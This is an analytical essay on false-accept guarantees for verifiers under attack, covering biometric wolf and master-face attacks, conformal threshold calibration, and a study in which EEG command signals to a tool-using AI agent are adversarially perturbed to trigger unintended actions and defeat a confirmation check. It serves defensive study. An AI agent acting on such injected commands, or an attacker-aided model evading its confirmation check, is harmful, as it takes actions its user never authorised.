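# Whether False-Accept Guarantees Are Possible When Attackers Can Perturb Verification Inputs

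## What a false-accept guarantee promises, and to whom

Verification is the task of deciding, from some piece of evidence, whether a claim is true. A phone checks that the face in front of it belongs to its owner, and a bank's telephone service checks that a voice belongs to the account holder. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, describe face verification as a one-to-one comparison: the system receives two images and decides whether they show the same person. Most such systems share a simple core. A model turns the input into a number, the score, and the system accepts when the score reaches a fixed value, the threshold. (Some systems compute a distance instead and accept when it is small enough, which comes to the same thing.)

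The false-accept rate (FAR) is the probability that the verifier accepts an input it should reject, and the true-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a genuine input. Much of the literature calls the FAR the false match rate or the false positive rate. Many papers report the equal error rate, which is the FAR at the threshold where the FAR equals the share of genuine inputs that the verifier rejects.

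The confirmation step is a newer use of the same method. Suppose a person uses a brain-computer interface to control a software agent, a language model that can operate tools. Scalp electrodes record an electroencephalogram (EEG), and a decoder turns a short window of that signal into a command. The command might be a decoding error, or someone might have tampered with the signal. So before carrying out the command, the agent asks for a second signal, the confirmation input, and a separate model, the confirmer, scores it for the requested action. In *Brain-Prompt Injection*, Tai (2026) tested this arrangement offline on recordings of 60 people who moved, or imagined moving, their left or right fist. The requested actions were all dummy cursor movements.

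Raising the threshold lowers the true-accept rate along with the false-accept rate (FAR), and the drop can be large. With one of the confirmers that Tai trained, a threshold set to target a FAR of .10 accepted 45 per cent of genuine confirmations, while one set to target .01 accepted 15 per cent. A designer can always reach a FAR of zero by rejecting everything, so a FAR means little unless the true-accept rate is reported with it.

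### Measured rates and guarantees

A measured rate describes what happened in a test. At a target of .05, the same confirmer accepted 42 of the 800 confirmation inputs that it should have rejected, a FAR of .0525 (95 per cent confidence interval .039 to .070). The interval covers chance variation in the sample of inputs, but not inputs from a different source, such as a person trying to get a false confirmation through.

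A guarantee is a bound that holds for every case in a stated class:

for every attacker in the class, Pr[the verifier accepts, given that it should reject] ≤ α

The target level α is the false-accept rate (FAR) that the designer promises not to exceed. The same bound can be provably true for one class of attackers and false for a slightly larger one, so a promise of "one in a thousand" is incomplete until the designer specifies the class.

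In face recognition, the class of attackers usually considered is weak. Testers take pairs of images of different people from a benchmark and measure the share that the system wrongly declares a match. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that this share equals an attacker's chance of success only if he presents an ordinary face and the benchmark represents the population well.

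### Four attackers

The person in that calculation is the zero-effort impostor, who presents his own ordinary input without trying to imitate the target. *iCTGAN* (Mo and Kumar, 2022), a study of systems that recognise people by their walk, uses the usual version of the test, in which each user's model is tested against the recordings of all the other users as impostors. In the confirmation case, the equivalent is an unaltered EEG window from a moment when the user was not confirming the requested action.

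An attacker may also leave the confirmation input alone and choose which user to impersonate, which request to trigger, or when to trigger it. This choice can matter a good deal because error rates differ between users. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) recounts that Doddington and colleagues gave the name "lambs" to users who are easy to impersonate. An attacker who can find the lambs succeeds more often than the average FAR suggests. He also does better if he does not care whom he matches. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) models a system that compares each input with every enrolled user, with the false match rate as the chance of success against each one. If those comparisons were independent, a rate of one in 10,000 and a database of 10,000 users would give him about a 63 per cent chance on a single attempt.

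The attacker who perturbs the confirmation input within a budget starts from a real input x and adds a change δ. The budget ε caps the size of that change. A common measure of size is the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which looks only at the largest change to any single number in the input:

‖δ‖∞ = max over i of |δᵢ| ≤ ε

An EEG window in Tai's experiments has 16 channels of 512 samples, or 8,192 numbers. With ε = .08, the attacker may change every number by up to .08 in standardised units, about 8 per cent of the signal's standard deviation. Each change is small, but he can coordinate all 8,192 so that they push the score the same way.

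An attacker who can submit any input faces no limit on the size of the perturbation. Such an attacker might have broken into the link between the sensor and the model, and can then send the model numbers that no sensor recorded.

How much damage an attacker can do also depends on what he knows. In the white-box setting, as Kilany and Mahfouz define it, he has the model's parameters, architecture, defences and gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest, and attacks such as projected gradient descent follow it step by step. With query access, he can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, which may be scores or just "accept" or "reject".

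Hiding the score gives limited protection. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) describes an attack on face recognition that uses only accept/reject answers. The system stores a template, a list of numbers that a model computes from the enrolled face. If the system compares templates by squared Euclidean distance, the templates it accepts fill a sphere around the stored one, so an attacker who finds the centre has the stored template. The paper's simple baseline estimates the centre by trying many faces and averaging the templates of those the system wrongly accepts.

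### The average input and the worst one

The FAR is an average over inputs. An attacker who can pick his input cares about the best one he can find. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, turned this difference into a measure, and a journal version by Une, Otsuka and Imai (2008) followed. They call an input a wolf if the system wrongly matches it with several people's templates. Write S_h for inputs taken from humans, S_A for all possible inputs including artificial ones, and T_h for the templates of all humans. Then:

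FAR = average over s in S_h, average over t in T_h, of Pr[match(s, t) = accept]

WAP = maximum over s in S_A, average over t in T_h, of Pr[match(s, t) = accept]

The wolf attack probability (WAP) is never smaller than the FAR, because the WAP is a maximum, the FAR is an average, and the maximum is taken over a larger set. The definition assumes an attacker who knows the matching algorithm completely but nothing about the victim's biometric. The WAP also limits how quickly the attacker can get through a whole population, because covering every template takes at least 1/WAP different wolves.

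The gap between the two quantities can be very large. Une and colleagues analyzed a fingerprint algorithm that compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and accepts when at least 25 of them agree in position and direction. They assumed 400 possible positions, four directions, and 40 minutiae in each template. A random input with 40 minutiae is then accepted with probability about 2⁻¹¹¹, while an input with a minutia at every one of the 400 positions is accepted with probability about 2⁻²¹. If the matcher requires only 10 agreeing minutiae, it accepts the 400-minutia input more than half the time. Ratha and colleagues, whose earlier estimate the paper revises, had argued that a system could easily detect and refuse such inputs, since no finger looks like that. Une and colleagues reply that this would be an extra countermeasure, and that an evaluator should first know how strong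 the algorithm is without it.

In their second example, a finger-vein matcher labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image in which every pixel is ambiguous therefore produces no mismatches. The matcher accepts it for every user at every threshold, so the matcher's WAP is 1 whatever its FAR. This result applies only to the matching algorithm. The researchers had not found such an image for the complete system, which first extracts the vein pattern from a photograph.

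WAP still averages over victims, because the attacker does not know whose template he faces. That uncertainty offers little protection in the confirmation case, because the attacker knows which action he wants and one confirmer may serve all users. If he also knows the confirmer and can submit any input, his success rate is 1 against any fixed confirmer that ever accepts genuine users, since accepted inputs must exist and he can send one.

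### Random inputs and master faces

In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) tested an attacker who knows only how many numbers the system expects and the range of each, and who submits vectors of uniformly random values. They rebuilt systems for four biometrics (gait, touchscreen swipes, faces and voices) with four types of classifier each, and tried a million random vectors on every user's model. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the average acceptance rate for random vectors was above the equal error rate. The worst was a face system built on a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It had an equal error rate of .03 but accepted random vectors at a rate of .78.

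A toy example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose the system uses a single feature between 0 and 1, the user's samples all fall below .5, and everyone else's fall above it. A classifier that draws the line at .5 makes no errors in testing, yet it accepts half of all random numbers in that range. Real systems have hundreds of features, and the user's own samples then occupy a tiny part of the space. Most of the rest contains no samples, so training does not penalize a classifier for accepting inputs there.

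Averaging over users hid some of the vulnerability. With random forests on voice data, the mean acceptance rate for random vectors was only .01, but the rate for one user was close to 1.

The attack assumes that the intruder has already bypassed the camera or touchscreen and any check that a live person is present. Zhao and colleagues also found a simple remedy: adding artificial noise to the training data as examples to reject. This cut the .78 acceptance rate to .00 without raising the FAR. It was less effective for linear classifiers, which still accepted random vectors at rates of .11 for faces and .06 for voices, above their FARs of .065 and .03. Mo and Kumar later tested the attack and the remedy on three gait datasets, and found that synthetic impostor samples from a generative model worked better than noise in most settings. Both remedies target random vectors, and neither study tested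 them against an attacker who searches for an input the system will accept.

Work on faces has gone further. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) treats a master face as a wolf that looks like a real face. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports single images that match more than 20 per cent of the identities in a standard dataset. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that nine images from earlier work covered 43.82 per cent of 5,749 identities at a threshold meant to give a FAR of .001. At that rate, nine ordinary faces would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

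Paik and colleagues cite several follow-up studies in which master faces did no better than zero-effort impostors against modern face recognition. Their own attack, from August 2026, did better. The attacker buys access to the same commercial service that the target system uses, learns the geometry of its templates from the similarity scores of his own image pairs, and builds faces that together match as many people as possible. Within 5 to 30 attempts on the target, these faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as ordinary ones at a false match rate of one in 100,000, for at most $100 in fees. The absolute risk is still low, at less than 0.3 per cent for thirty attempts even with a 9.5-fold increase. But the attacker exceeded the published rate without a photograph of the victim or access to the system's internals.

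### When the promise can hold

A designer can guarantee a false-accept rate (FAR) against an active attacker only under conditions the designer can specify. If the attacker cannot alter the confirmation input, and its scores behave like those of the held-out examples used to set the threshold, split-conformal calibration keeps the FAR at or below α on average, however strongly the attacker manipulates the original command. This average guarantee does not extend to cases the attacker hand-picks. It also no longer holds if the attacker can alter the confirmation input. In Tai's test, with a target of .05, the FAR was .053 when the attacker could not alter the confirmation window and .998 when the attacker could perturb it with ε = .08. The designer can still make a weaker guarantee by knowing the attacker's perturbation budget and proving how far any change within it could move the score, but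 this usually means rejecting more genuine users. If the attacker can submit any input, the check has to depend on something the attacker does not know.

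## The bound when the attacker cannot touch the confirmation input

If the attacker can tamper only with the original command, a designer can bound the false-accept rate (FAR) without knowing how the confirmer works or how brain signals are distributed. The proof depends only on how the scores rank. If a designer sorts the scores of many inputs that the confirmer should reject, and one more such input arrives from the same source, its score is equally likely to land at any place in the order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this method, called split-conformal calibration, to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. Tai applies it to EEG confirmation and describes the mathematics as textbook material, but adds a list of the assumptions the method needs in this setting, and a test.

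### The counting argument

The designer splits the recordings into a training set and a calibration set, and trains the confirmer on the training set alone. For a target action t, the designer then collects the negatives, which are the calibration windows in which the user was not performing t. Say there are m of them. The confirmer scores each one for t, and the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the score in position

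k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Now a new negative arrives. Assume that its score and the m calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order one lists them. Independent draws from a single distribution have this property. Assume also that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to rank first, second, or anywhere up to last among the m + 1. It lies above the threshold exactly when its rank is k + 1 or higher, and m + 1 − k ranks satisfy that. So

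Pr[a new negative scores above the threshold] = (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1) = ⌊α(m + 1)⌋/(m + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With 99 negatives and α = .05, k is ⌈.95 × 100⌉ = 95. Four of the 99 calibration scores lie above the 95th. A new negative passes if it ranks 96th through 100th among all 100 scores, which has probability exactly .05.

The "+ 1" matters when m is small. With 20 calibration negatives and a 5 per cent target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest score, and a new negative passes with probability 1/21, or .048. A more obvious method would set the threshold so that at most 5 per cent of the calibration negatives exceed it. This puts the threshold at the 19th-lowest score, so a new negative passes if it ranks 20th or 21st out of 21, a probability of .095, nearly twice the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the error rate on the calibration set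 is a noisy estimate of the true one, so the threshold has to be slightly stricter to compensate.

Tai also requires t to be the confirmer's top-scoring action. This can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the bound still holds.

The bound does not depend on the confirmer's accuracy. A confirmer that produced random scores would still satisfy it, accepting about 5 per cent of negatives and about 5 per cent of genuine confirmations. A more accurate confirmer would have a higher true-accept rate under the same bound.

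### Ties and very small targets

Tai's rule accepts scores equal to or above the threshold, but the bound covers that rule only if ties never happen. Suppose a confirmer gives every input a score of .7. The threshold is then .7, so Tai's rule accepts every input, whereas a rule that accepts only scores above the threshold accepts none. Less extreme ties are common with some models. For example, a random forest of 100 trees that reports its share of votes can produce only 101 different scores.

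The fix is to accept only scores strictly above the threshold. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) gives the bound in this form, which holds even when scores tie, because at most m + 1 − k of the m + 1 scores can lie strictly above the one in position k. Ties should be rare with the neural networks in Tai's test, so the change would probably make little difference there, but it takes no extra work.

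The rule also requires a minimum number of negatives. With 99 negatives and α = .005, k is ⌈.995 × 100⌉ = 100, but there are only 99 scores. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) excludes such cases by calling a pair of sample size and target level "feasible" only if the required position exists. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles them by adding an infinite score to the list, which makes the threshold infinite, so the confirmer rejects everything.

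This happens whenever α is below 1/(m + 1). Guaranteeing at most one false accept in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 negatives for each target action. A rate of one in 100,000, which Paik and colleagues used to test face recognition, would require 99,999. With 3.2-second windows, as in Tai's test, recording that many negatives would take about 89 hours of EEG for one action.

### What the average covers

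The probability in the bound averages over both the new input and the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the guarantee describes what to expect if one kept redrawing the calibration set, but a designer normally draws it once and then uses the resulting threshold for months.

That threshold may be too low. With 99 independent negatives and α = .05 again, about five scores should fall in the top 5 per cent of the score distribution. If four or fewer do, the 95th score lies below the true cut-off and the FAR is above .05. The binomial probability of this is about 44 per cent. So the FAR averages .05 over all possible calibration sets, but it exceeds .05 for nearly half of them.

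A designer who wants a guarantee for the particular threshold in use can pick a higher position. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a procedure for this, using the statistical term "type I error" for the FAR. The procedure computes the chance that each position would leave the FAR above α, and chooses a position where that chance is small enough. With 99 negatives, a target of .05 and at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it, the threshold moves from the 95th score to the 98th. This lowers the average FAR to .02, but more genuine confirmations are rejected. The procedure also requires at least 59 negatives, against 19 for the average version, and assumes independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

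Tai proves only the average version, and neither version covers cases that an attacker hand-picks.

### Where the proof uses each assumption

Tai's Corollary 3 turns the counting argument into a security claim. The attacker perturbs the command window so that the decoder reads an action t that the user did not intend. The corollary bounds the probability that the system then confirms t and carries it out:

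Pr[unauthorised confirmed action t] ≤ α

The bound rests on two assumptions. The first, non-controllability, is that the attacker cannot change the confirmation input. The second, acquisition isolation, is that the system captures the confirmation input in a way that makes its score exchangeable with calibration scores the attacker cannot influence.

Non-controllability means the attacker can perturb only the command window, so the confirmation window is the same as it would have been without the attack. Acquisition isolation then makes that window's score exchangeable with the scores of the calibration negatives, so the counting argument applies and the probability of a false accept is at most α. An unauthorised action requires a false accept, so its probability is also at most α.

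The bound does not depend on how strongly the attacker perturbs the command. Tai states the corollary for perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget, but the proof does not use the budget, so the same bound would hold even if the attacker replaced the entire command window with made-up numbers.

Acquisition isolation requires, first, that the attacker have no influence over the calibration set. Suppose he can add 100 fake negatives with very low scores to the 99 real ones. The rule now takes the 190th of 199 scores, which is the 90th of the real ones. Real negatives then pass at a rate of .10 instead of .05, even though he has not touched the confirmation input or the confirmer.

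The second requirement is exchangeability. Tai's wording refers to the "marginal score distribution" of the confirmation session, but exchangeability requires more than each score having the same distribution on its own. A designer might pick one person at random and record all 99 negatives from that person in a few minutes. If scores differ a lot between people but hardly at all within one person, the 99 scores will be nearly identical, and another randomly chosen person's score will lie above almost all of them about half the time. A calibration set therefore needs enough people as well as enough windows.

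### The test on recorded brain signals

The data come from the public *EEG Motor Movement/Imagery Dataset* (Schalk, 2009), recorded with 64 scalp electrodes at 160 samples per second. In the relevant runs, a target appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the person opened and closed the fist on that side, or imagined doing so, until the target disappeared. Tai used six runs from each of 60 people, for a total of 5,400 events, and kept 16 of the 64 channels.

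Each trial paired a command window with a separate confirmation window. The attacker perturbed the command window so that the decoder read the wrong fist. The confirmation window was clean and showed the fist the person had moved or imagined moving. A false accept therefore meant the confirmer mistook one fist for the other, with a score high enough to pass. Tai ran the experiment with ten random seeds and 80 such cases per seed, and pooled the 800 results.

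Tai tested two small neural networks as confirmers. TinyEEGNetB identified the correct fist in 79.6 per cent of windows, and EEGNetV4 did so in 81.4 per cent. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Target α | TinyEEGNetB: FAR | TinyEEGNetB: true-accept rate | EEGNetV4: FAR | EEGNetV4: true-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .005 | .000 (.000–.005) | .060 | .003 (.001–.009) | .104 |
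| .01 | .004 (.001–.011) | .150 | .006 (.003–.015) | .191 |
| .02 | .014 (.008–.025) | .210 | .013 (.007–.023) | .266 |
| .03 | .029 (.019–.043) | .247 | .031 (.021–.046) | .305 |
| .05 | .053 (.039–.070) | .335 | .048 (.035–.065) | .370 |
| .10 | .119 (.098–.143) | .452 | .098 (.079–.120) | .468 |

The measured FARs follow the targets closely. Three of the twelve are above target, but their intervals all include the target. Tai writes that TinyEEGNetB stayed at or below target at every level up to .05, but its FAR at .05 was .0525. An FAR slightly above target in a single experiment is not evidence against the theorem, which bounds an average. Windows from the same person are not independent, so Tai also computed intervals by resampling whole people, and these were almost the same.

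### The cost in refused confirmations

TinyEEGNetB and EEGNetV4 both refused most genuine confirmations. At a target of .05, they refused 66.5 and 63 per cent respectively. This rose to 85 and 81 per cent at .01, and to about 94 and 90 per cent at .005.

The confirmers reject most genuine confirmations, even though they are right about 80 per cent of the time, because the threshold has to sit above roughly 95 per cent of the wrong-fist scores and most right-fist scores lie below that point. They do better than random scores, which would have let through only 5 per cent of genuine confirmations at this target, but not well enough for a usable check.

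Letting the user try again would reverse some refusals, but every try is another chance of a false accept. If the bound holds for each of three tries, the chance of at least one false accept could be as high as 3α, or .15 at this target. A designer who wants .05 across all three tries has to set a stricter threshold for each.

Larger networks did not help. Tai trained EEGNetV4 in four sizes, from 554 to 4,258 parameters. At a target FAR of .05, the true-accept rate stayed between .359 and .385, and the measured FAR ranged from .048 to .063. Tai attributes the plateau to the dataset, which has only about 480 training events, and leaves open whether more data or a much larger model would do better. The people in these recordings were following a target on a screen, not confirming anything, and a signal designed for confirmation might be easier to recognise.

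The paper's abstract overstates the true-accept rate at α = .005. It pairs the FAR of .000 with a true-accept rate of .150, but the results table gives .060, and .150 belongs to α = .01. Tai also claims that EEGNetV4 improves on TinyEEGNetB on both measures at every level, which is too strong. EEGNetV4 accepted more genuine confirmations at all six levels, but its FAR was higher at .005, .01 and .03. These differences are well within the margin of error, and EEGNetV4 at α = .02 beat TinyEEGNetB at α = .03 on both measures, so EEGNetV4 is probably the better confirmer.

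### Calibrating on data the confirmer has already seen

The split between training and calibration data is easy to get wrong. Tai's first version made this mistake by training the confirmer on the calibration windows as well. Training lowers the scores of negatives in the training data, so the calibration negatives scored lower than new negatives, and the threshold was too low.

The problem did not show up in the calibration data. With a target of .05, the confirmer accepted 4.6 and 4.7 per cent of the calibration negatives for the two fists, but 17.8 per cent on the test data. With a target of .01, it accepted less than 1 per cent of the calibration negatives, but 9.1 per cent on the test data.

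Tai later compares this "leaky" calibration with the correct procedure and gives FARs of .0912 and .0525, respectively, at a target of .05. The first number appears to come from the wrong row. The earlier results table lists .091 at a target of .01, with the same confidence interval (.073 to .113), and .178 at a target of .05. If that table is right, the leaky and correct FARs are .178 and .053 at a target of .05, and .091 and .004 at a target of .01, so the later comparison understates the harm from the leak.

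The leak also made the confirmer look more useful than it was. The leaky version accepted 57 per cent of clean commands at a nominal target of .05 and 46 per cent at .01. But at the nominal .01 its false-accept rate was .091, and both that rate and its acceptance of clean commands are close to what the correct procedure gives at a target of .10. The leak seems mostly to have caused the threshold to be labelled with a stricter target than it met. Tai's list of primary results still includes the leaky figures.

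### What the experiments did not test

Two of Tai's further checks add little. One varied the attacker's budget on the command window from .04 to .32. The FAR was exactly .0525 every time, as it had to be, because the confirmer never receives the command window. Tai acknowledges this and presents the result only as a check that no programming error had let the attack leak into the confirmation data.

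The other check reduced the number of calibration negatives from 800 to 160. Tai reports that the FAR stayed below .05, while the upper end of the confidence interval shrank from .088 to .070 as the calibration set grew. These numbers are hard to reconcile. An upper end of .070 corresponds to 42 false accepts in 800, a rate above .05. The width of the interval also depends on the number of test cases, not on the size of the calibration set. Seven false accepts in 160 test cases would give an upper end of .088, so the number of test cases may have changed along with the calibration set. Either way, the check is weak evidence about small calibration sets.

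A more important comparison concerns acquisition isolation. Tai varied where the confirmation window came from, at a target of .05:

- same person and same session as the command (archetype A): FAR .053
- a different person (archetype B): FAR .048
- same person, different run on the same day (cross-run B): FAR .040

Tai concludes that the experiments show both assumptions to be individually necessary. The experiments show a clear contrast for non-controllability, where the FAR went to nearly 1 when the attacker could perturb the confirmation window, but none for acquisition isolation. Archetype A was supposed to lack isolation and archetype B to have it, yet their FARs were about the same, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals.

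The comparison could hardly have come out otherwise, because the proof needs the confirmation score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores and does not depend on how the confirmation window relates to the command window. Changing who supplied the command window, or which run it came from, does not affect exchangeability. To test isolation, Tai would have had to break exchangeability, for example by calibrating on one group of people and testing on another, or by tampering with the calibration set.

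The bound can also fail as conditions change over time. Tai notes that each person's recordings all come from one day, so nobody took the headset off and put it back on, and the electrodes' electrical contact had little time to drift. A real confirmation step would be calibrated on one day and used on others. The data cannot show what the FAR would be then, and Tai says that a separate field study would be needed.

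The choice of negatives limits the result too. In every negative test window, the person moved, or imagined moving, the other fist. Schalk's recordings also contain rest periods, but Tai used only the fist events. A person who is resting, talking or reaching for a cup is not confirming anything either, but the bound does not cover those windows unless the calibration set includes similar ones.

Some evidence from medical EEG suggests that the bound can fail for people who were not in the calibration data. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin et al., 2026) uses split-conformal calibration to produce sets of labels that should contain the correct one with probability 1 − α. The proof is the same as for the FAR bound, and coverage below 1 − α corresponds to a FAR above α in a confirmation step. The paper compares a random split of the recordings with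 a split that keeps calibration and test patients apart. With separate patients, every method tested fell well short of its target coverage on a task with six types of EEG event, and somewhat short on a simpler task of telling normal recordings from abnormal ones.

The six-type result needs caution because the standard method reached a coverage of only .53 on that task, against a target of .80, even with the random split. A truly random split makes the examples exchangeable, and the theorem rules out an average shortfall of that size for exchangeable examples, so something other than new patients must have caused it. The simpler task gives a cleaner comparison, because the standard method met its target with the random split and missed it only when the patients were new. Chatterjee and colleagues also tried calibrating each test example on the calibration examples most similar to it. This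 raised coverage on the six-type task from .53 to .87 with the random split, but coverage still fell short of the target when the patients were new.

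## Attackers who choose the case instead of altering the input

Split-conformal calibration bounds only the average FAR, so an attacker can succeed with probability above α without altering the confirmation input, by choosing whom to attack, when, and how often.

Suppose the FAR is .30 for one user in ten and .022 for everyone else. The average is then

.1 × .30 + .9 × .022 ≈ .05

The system meets its promised average false-accept rate of 5 per cent, but an attacker who knows which users are in the weak tenth can target them and succeed 30 per cent of the time.

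Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over all cases, and conditional if it holds for each kind of case separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, an average FAR of α limits a group's FAR only to α/δ, where δ is the group's share of the negatives. At α = .05, a group that makes up a tenth of the negatives could have a FAR of .50, and one that makes up a twentieth could have a FAR of 1.

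Published figures for phones are averages too. Apple says the chance that a random person can unlock someone else's phone with Face ID is less than one in a million, but higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13.

Tai gives FARs only for all users together. However, resampling whole people produced a confidence interval almost the same width as the ordinary one, which suggests that the false accepts were not heavily concentrated on a few people. If a tenth of the 60 people had a FAR of .30 and the rest had .022, the interval from resampling people would have been roughly 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary one, assuming about the same number of test cases per person. The similar widths don't rule out a milder imbalance or a single user with a FAR of .30.

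### Guarantees for every group

Without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee a FAR of at most α for every user in every circumstance. Barber and colleagues restate a proof, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, of the equivalent result for prediction intervals, and the argument carries over to verification. Suppose the designer describes each case by continuous measurements, such as the time of day and the electrical resistance at each electrode. No calibration example will match a new case exactly, so the data cannot rule out that negatives score as high as genuine confirmations in exactly these circumstances. To keep the guarantee even then, the rule must accept the highest possible score with probability at most α. The same limit would apply to genuine users, so the true-accept rate could not exceed α either.

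A weaker promise covers every group that makes up at least a share δ of the negatives, whether or not the designer has thought of that group. The simple way to keep it is to calibrate for a marginal target of αδ. False accepts within the group cannot outnumber false accepts overall, so

δ × FAR(group) ≤ αδ, and therefore FAR(group) ≤ α

Guaranteeing a false-accept rate of .05 on any tenth of the negatives means calibrating at .005, and at that level Tai's two confirmers accepted only 6 and 10 per cent of genuine confirmations. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no assumption-free method does substantially better than this kind of stricter calibration.

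Groups that the designer names in advance are much easier to protect. The impossibility proof does not apply to a feature whose values repeat, such as the user's name. If the designer sets each user's threshold from that user's own negatives, the bound holds for each user. Getting enough data is difficult, however. Tai's recordings contain 90 events per person, or roughly 45 negatives for each fist, so even if all of them went into calibration, the lowest usable target would be 1/46, or about .022. Barber and colleagues also handle overlapping groups, in effect by applying the strictest threshold of any group containing the case. This works well only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of calibration data.

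A stricter threshold can guard against an unlucky calibration set, but the resulting guarantee still averages over the test cases, as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) points out. It therefore does not solve the problem of attackers who choose the case.

### Choosing the moment and the request

The same problem arises if an attacker chooses when to trigger the request. The confirmation windows then come only from moments he picks, so their scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, even though he has not altered the windows.

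Suppose 1 per cent of the time the user is doing something with one hand that the confirmer always mistakes for a confirmation. Those moments add only .01 to the average FAR, so the average can still be .05 if the rate is about .04 the rest of the time. An attacker who can see the user and waits for such a moment succeeds every time.

Choosing the easiest action to request helps the attacker less, because Tai calibrates a separate threshold for each action and the bound holds for each one. But with more than two actions, the negatives for each action are a mixture of all the others, so the bound limits only the average FAR across them. If four other actions are equally common and the confirmer confuses only one of them with the requested action, the FAR for that one can be .20 while the average is .05. The attacker can exploit this by waiting until the user is performing that action. Tai's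 test had only two actions, so it could not show this effect.

### Repeated attempts

The sum rule that limits a user's three tries to 3α also limits an attacker's n attempts to nα, however the attempts are related. If they are independent and each succeeds with probability α, the chance of at least one false accept is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

For ten attempts at α = .05, the chance that at least one is falsely accepted is at most .50, however the attempts are related. If they were independent, it would be 1 − .95¹⁰, or about .40. Attempts against one system share a threshold, so they are not quite independent, but this lowers the chance only slightly, to about .39 with 99 independent calibration negatives. If the attempts all produced nearly the same signal, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay near .05.

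Repeated attempts do the most damage when the attacker can also choose the victim. In the example with the weak tenth, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − .70¹⁰, or about .97, against a weak user. It is .20 against one of the other users and .28 against a user chosen at random.

*Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* puts the average number of attempts needed to impersonate one user at one divided by the false match rate, or 20 attempts at a rate of .05 and a million at one in a million. The chance of a false match also rises with the number of enrolled fingers. Apple says the chance of a random match on its fingerprint reader is below 1 in 50,000 with one finger enrolled and up to 1 in 10,000 with five. It allows five failed attempts before asking for a passcode, which would limit a random person's total chance to about 1 in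 2,000 with five fingers enrolled. NIST, the US standards agency, also requires services to limit failed attempts.

### Calibration pairs that share an identity

Many verifiers compare a probe, which someone presents, with a reference on file. Designers often set the threshold by scoring every pair of different identities in a calibration set. One image each of 1,000 identities gives 499,500 pairs, which seems like enough for a target false-accept rate of one in 100,000.

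Khazem (2026) shows in *Identities, Not Pairs* that the calibration pairs are not independent, because each identity appears in 999 of them. Some identities are wolves, meaning that they resemble a large share of the others. Khazem also calls them hubs, a term from information retrieval. A single hub in the calibration set raises hundreds of scores at once. If the set contains no hubs, nothing in it shows that they exist.

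Suppose one identity in 10,000 is a hub that scores above .8 against half the population, while ordinary pairs of different identities never score that high. About 90 per cent of calibration sets of 1,000 identities will contain no hub, so their thresholds will be below .8. In use, about 2 in 10,000 comparisons will include a hub's image, and the system will accept at least half of them. The FAR will therefore be at least one in 10,000, which is ten times the target.

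Khazem's Theorem 1 shows that any method that sets the threshold from calibration data alone must be very strict to avoid this problem. Suppose a hub scores at least c against a share ρ of the population, and a method keeps the FAR at or below α for every population in which identities are exchangeable. Let q be the probability that the method sets the threshold at or below c when the calibration set contains no hub.

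Now take m + 2 images, exactly one of them from a hub, and shuffle them. Use the first m for calibration and the last two as the trial, the comparison that the system has to judge. The hub lands in the trial with probability 2/(m + 2). The calibration set then has no hub, so the threshold is at or below c with probability q, and the trial scores at least c with probability at least ρ. So

α ≥ FAR ≥ (2/(m + 2)) × q × ρ, and therefore q ≤ (m + 2)α/(2ρ)

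With m = 1,000, α = .00001 and ρ = .5, q is at most about .01. In 99 per cent of hub-free calibration sets, the threshold has to be above the score a hub would get, and the system rejects every genuine pair that scores below the threshold. This happens even if the population has no hubs, because the method cannot rule them out. The theorem describes the worst case, and Khazem says nobody knows how close real systems come to it.

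One valid method is to divide the 1,000 calibration images into 500 pairs that share no identity and apply split-conformal calibration to the pairs. The lowest usable target is then 1/501, about 200 times higher than one in 100,000.

### Ranking the trial among all pairs

Khazem's alternative, called COVE, has no fixed threshold. For each trial it adds the probe and the reference to the m calibration images and scores every pair among the m + 2. There are

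N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2

such pairs. COVE counts how many score at least as high as the trial pair, including the trial pair itself, and accepts if that count is at most k = ⌊αN⌋. With m = 1,000 and α = .00001, N is 501,501 and k is 5.

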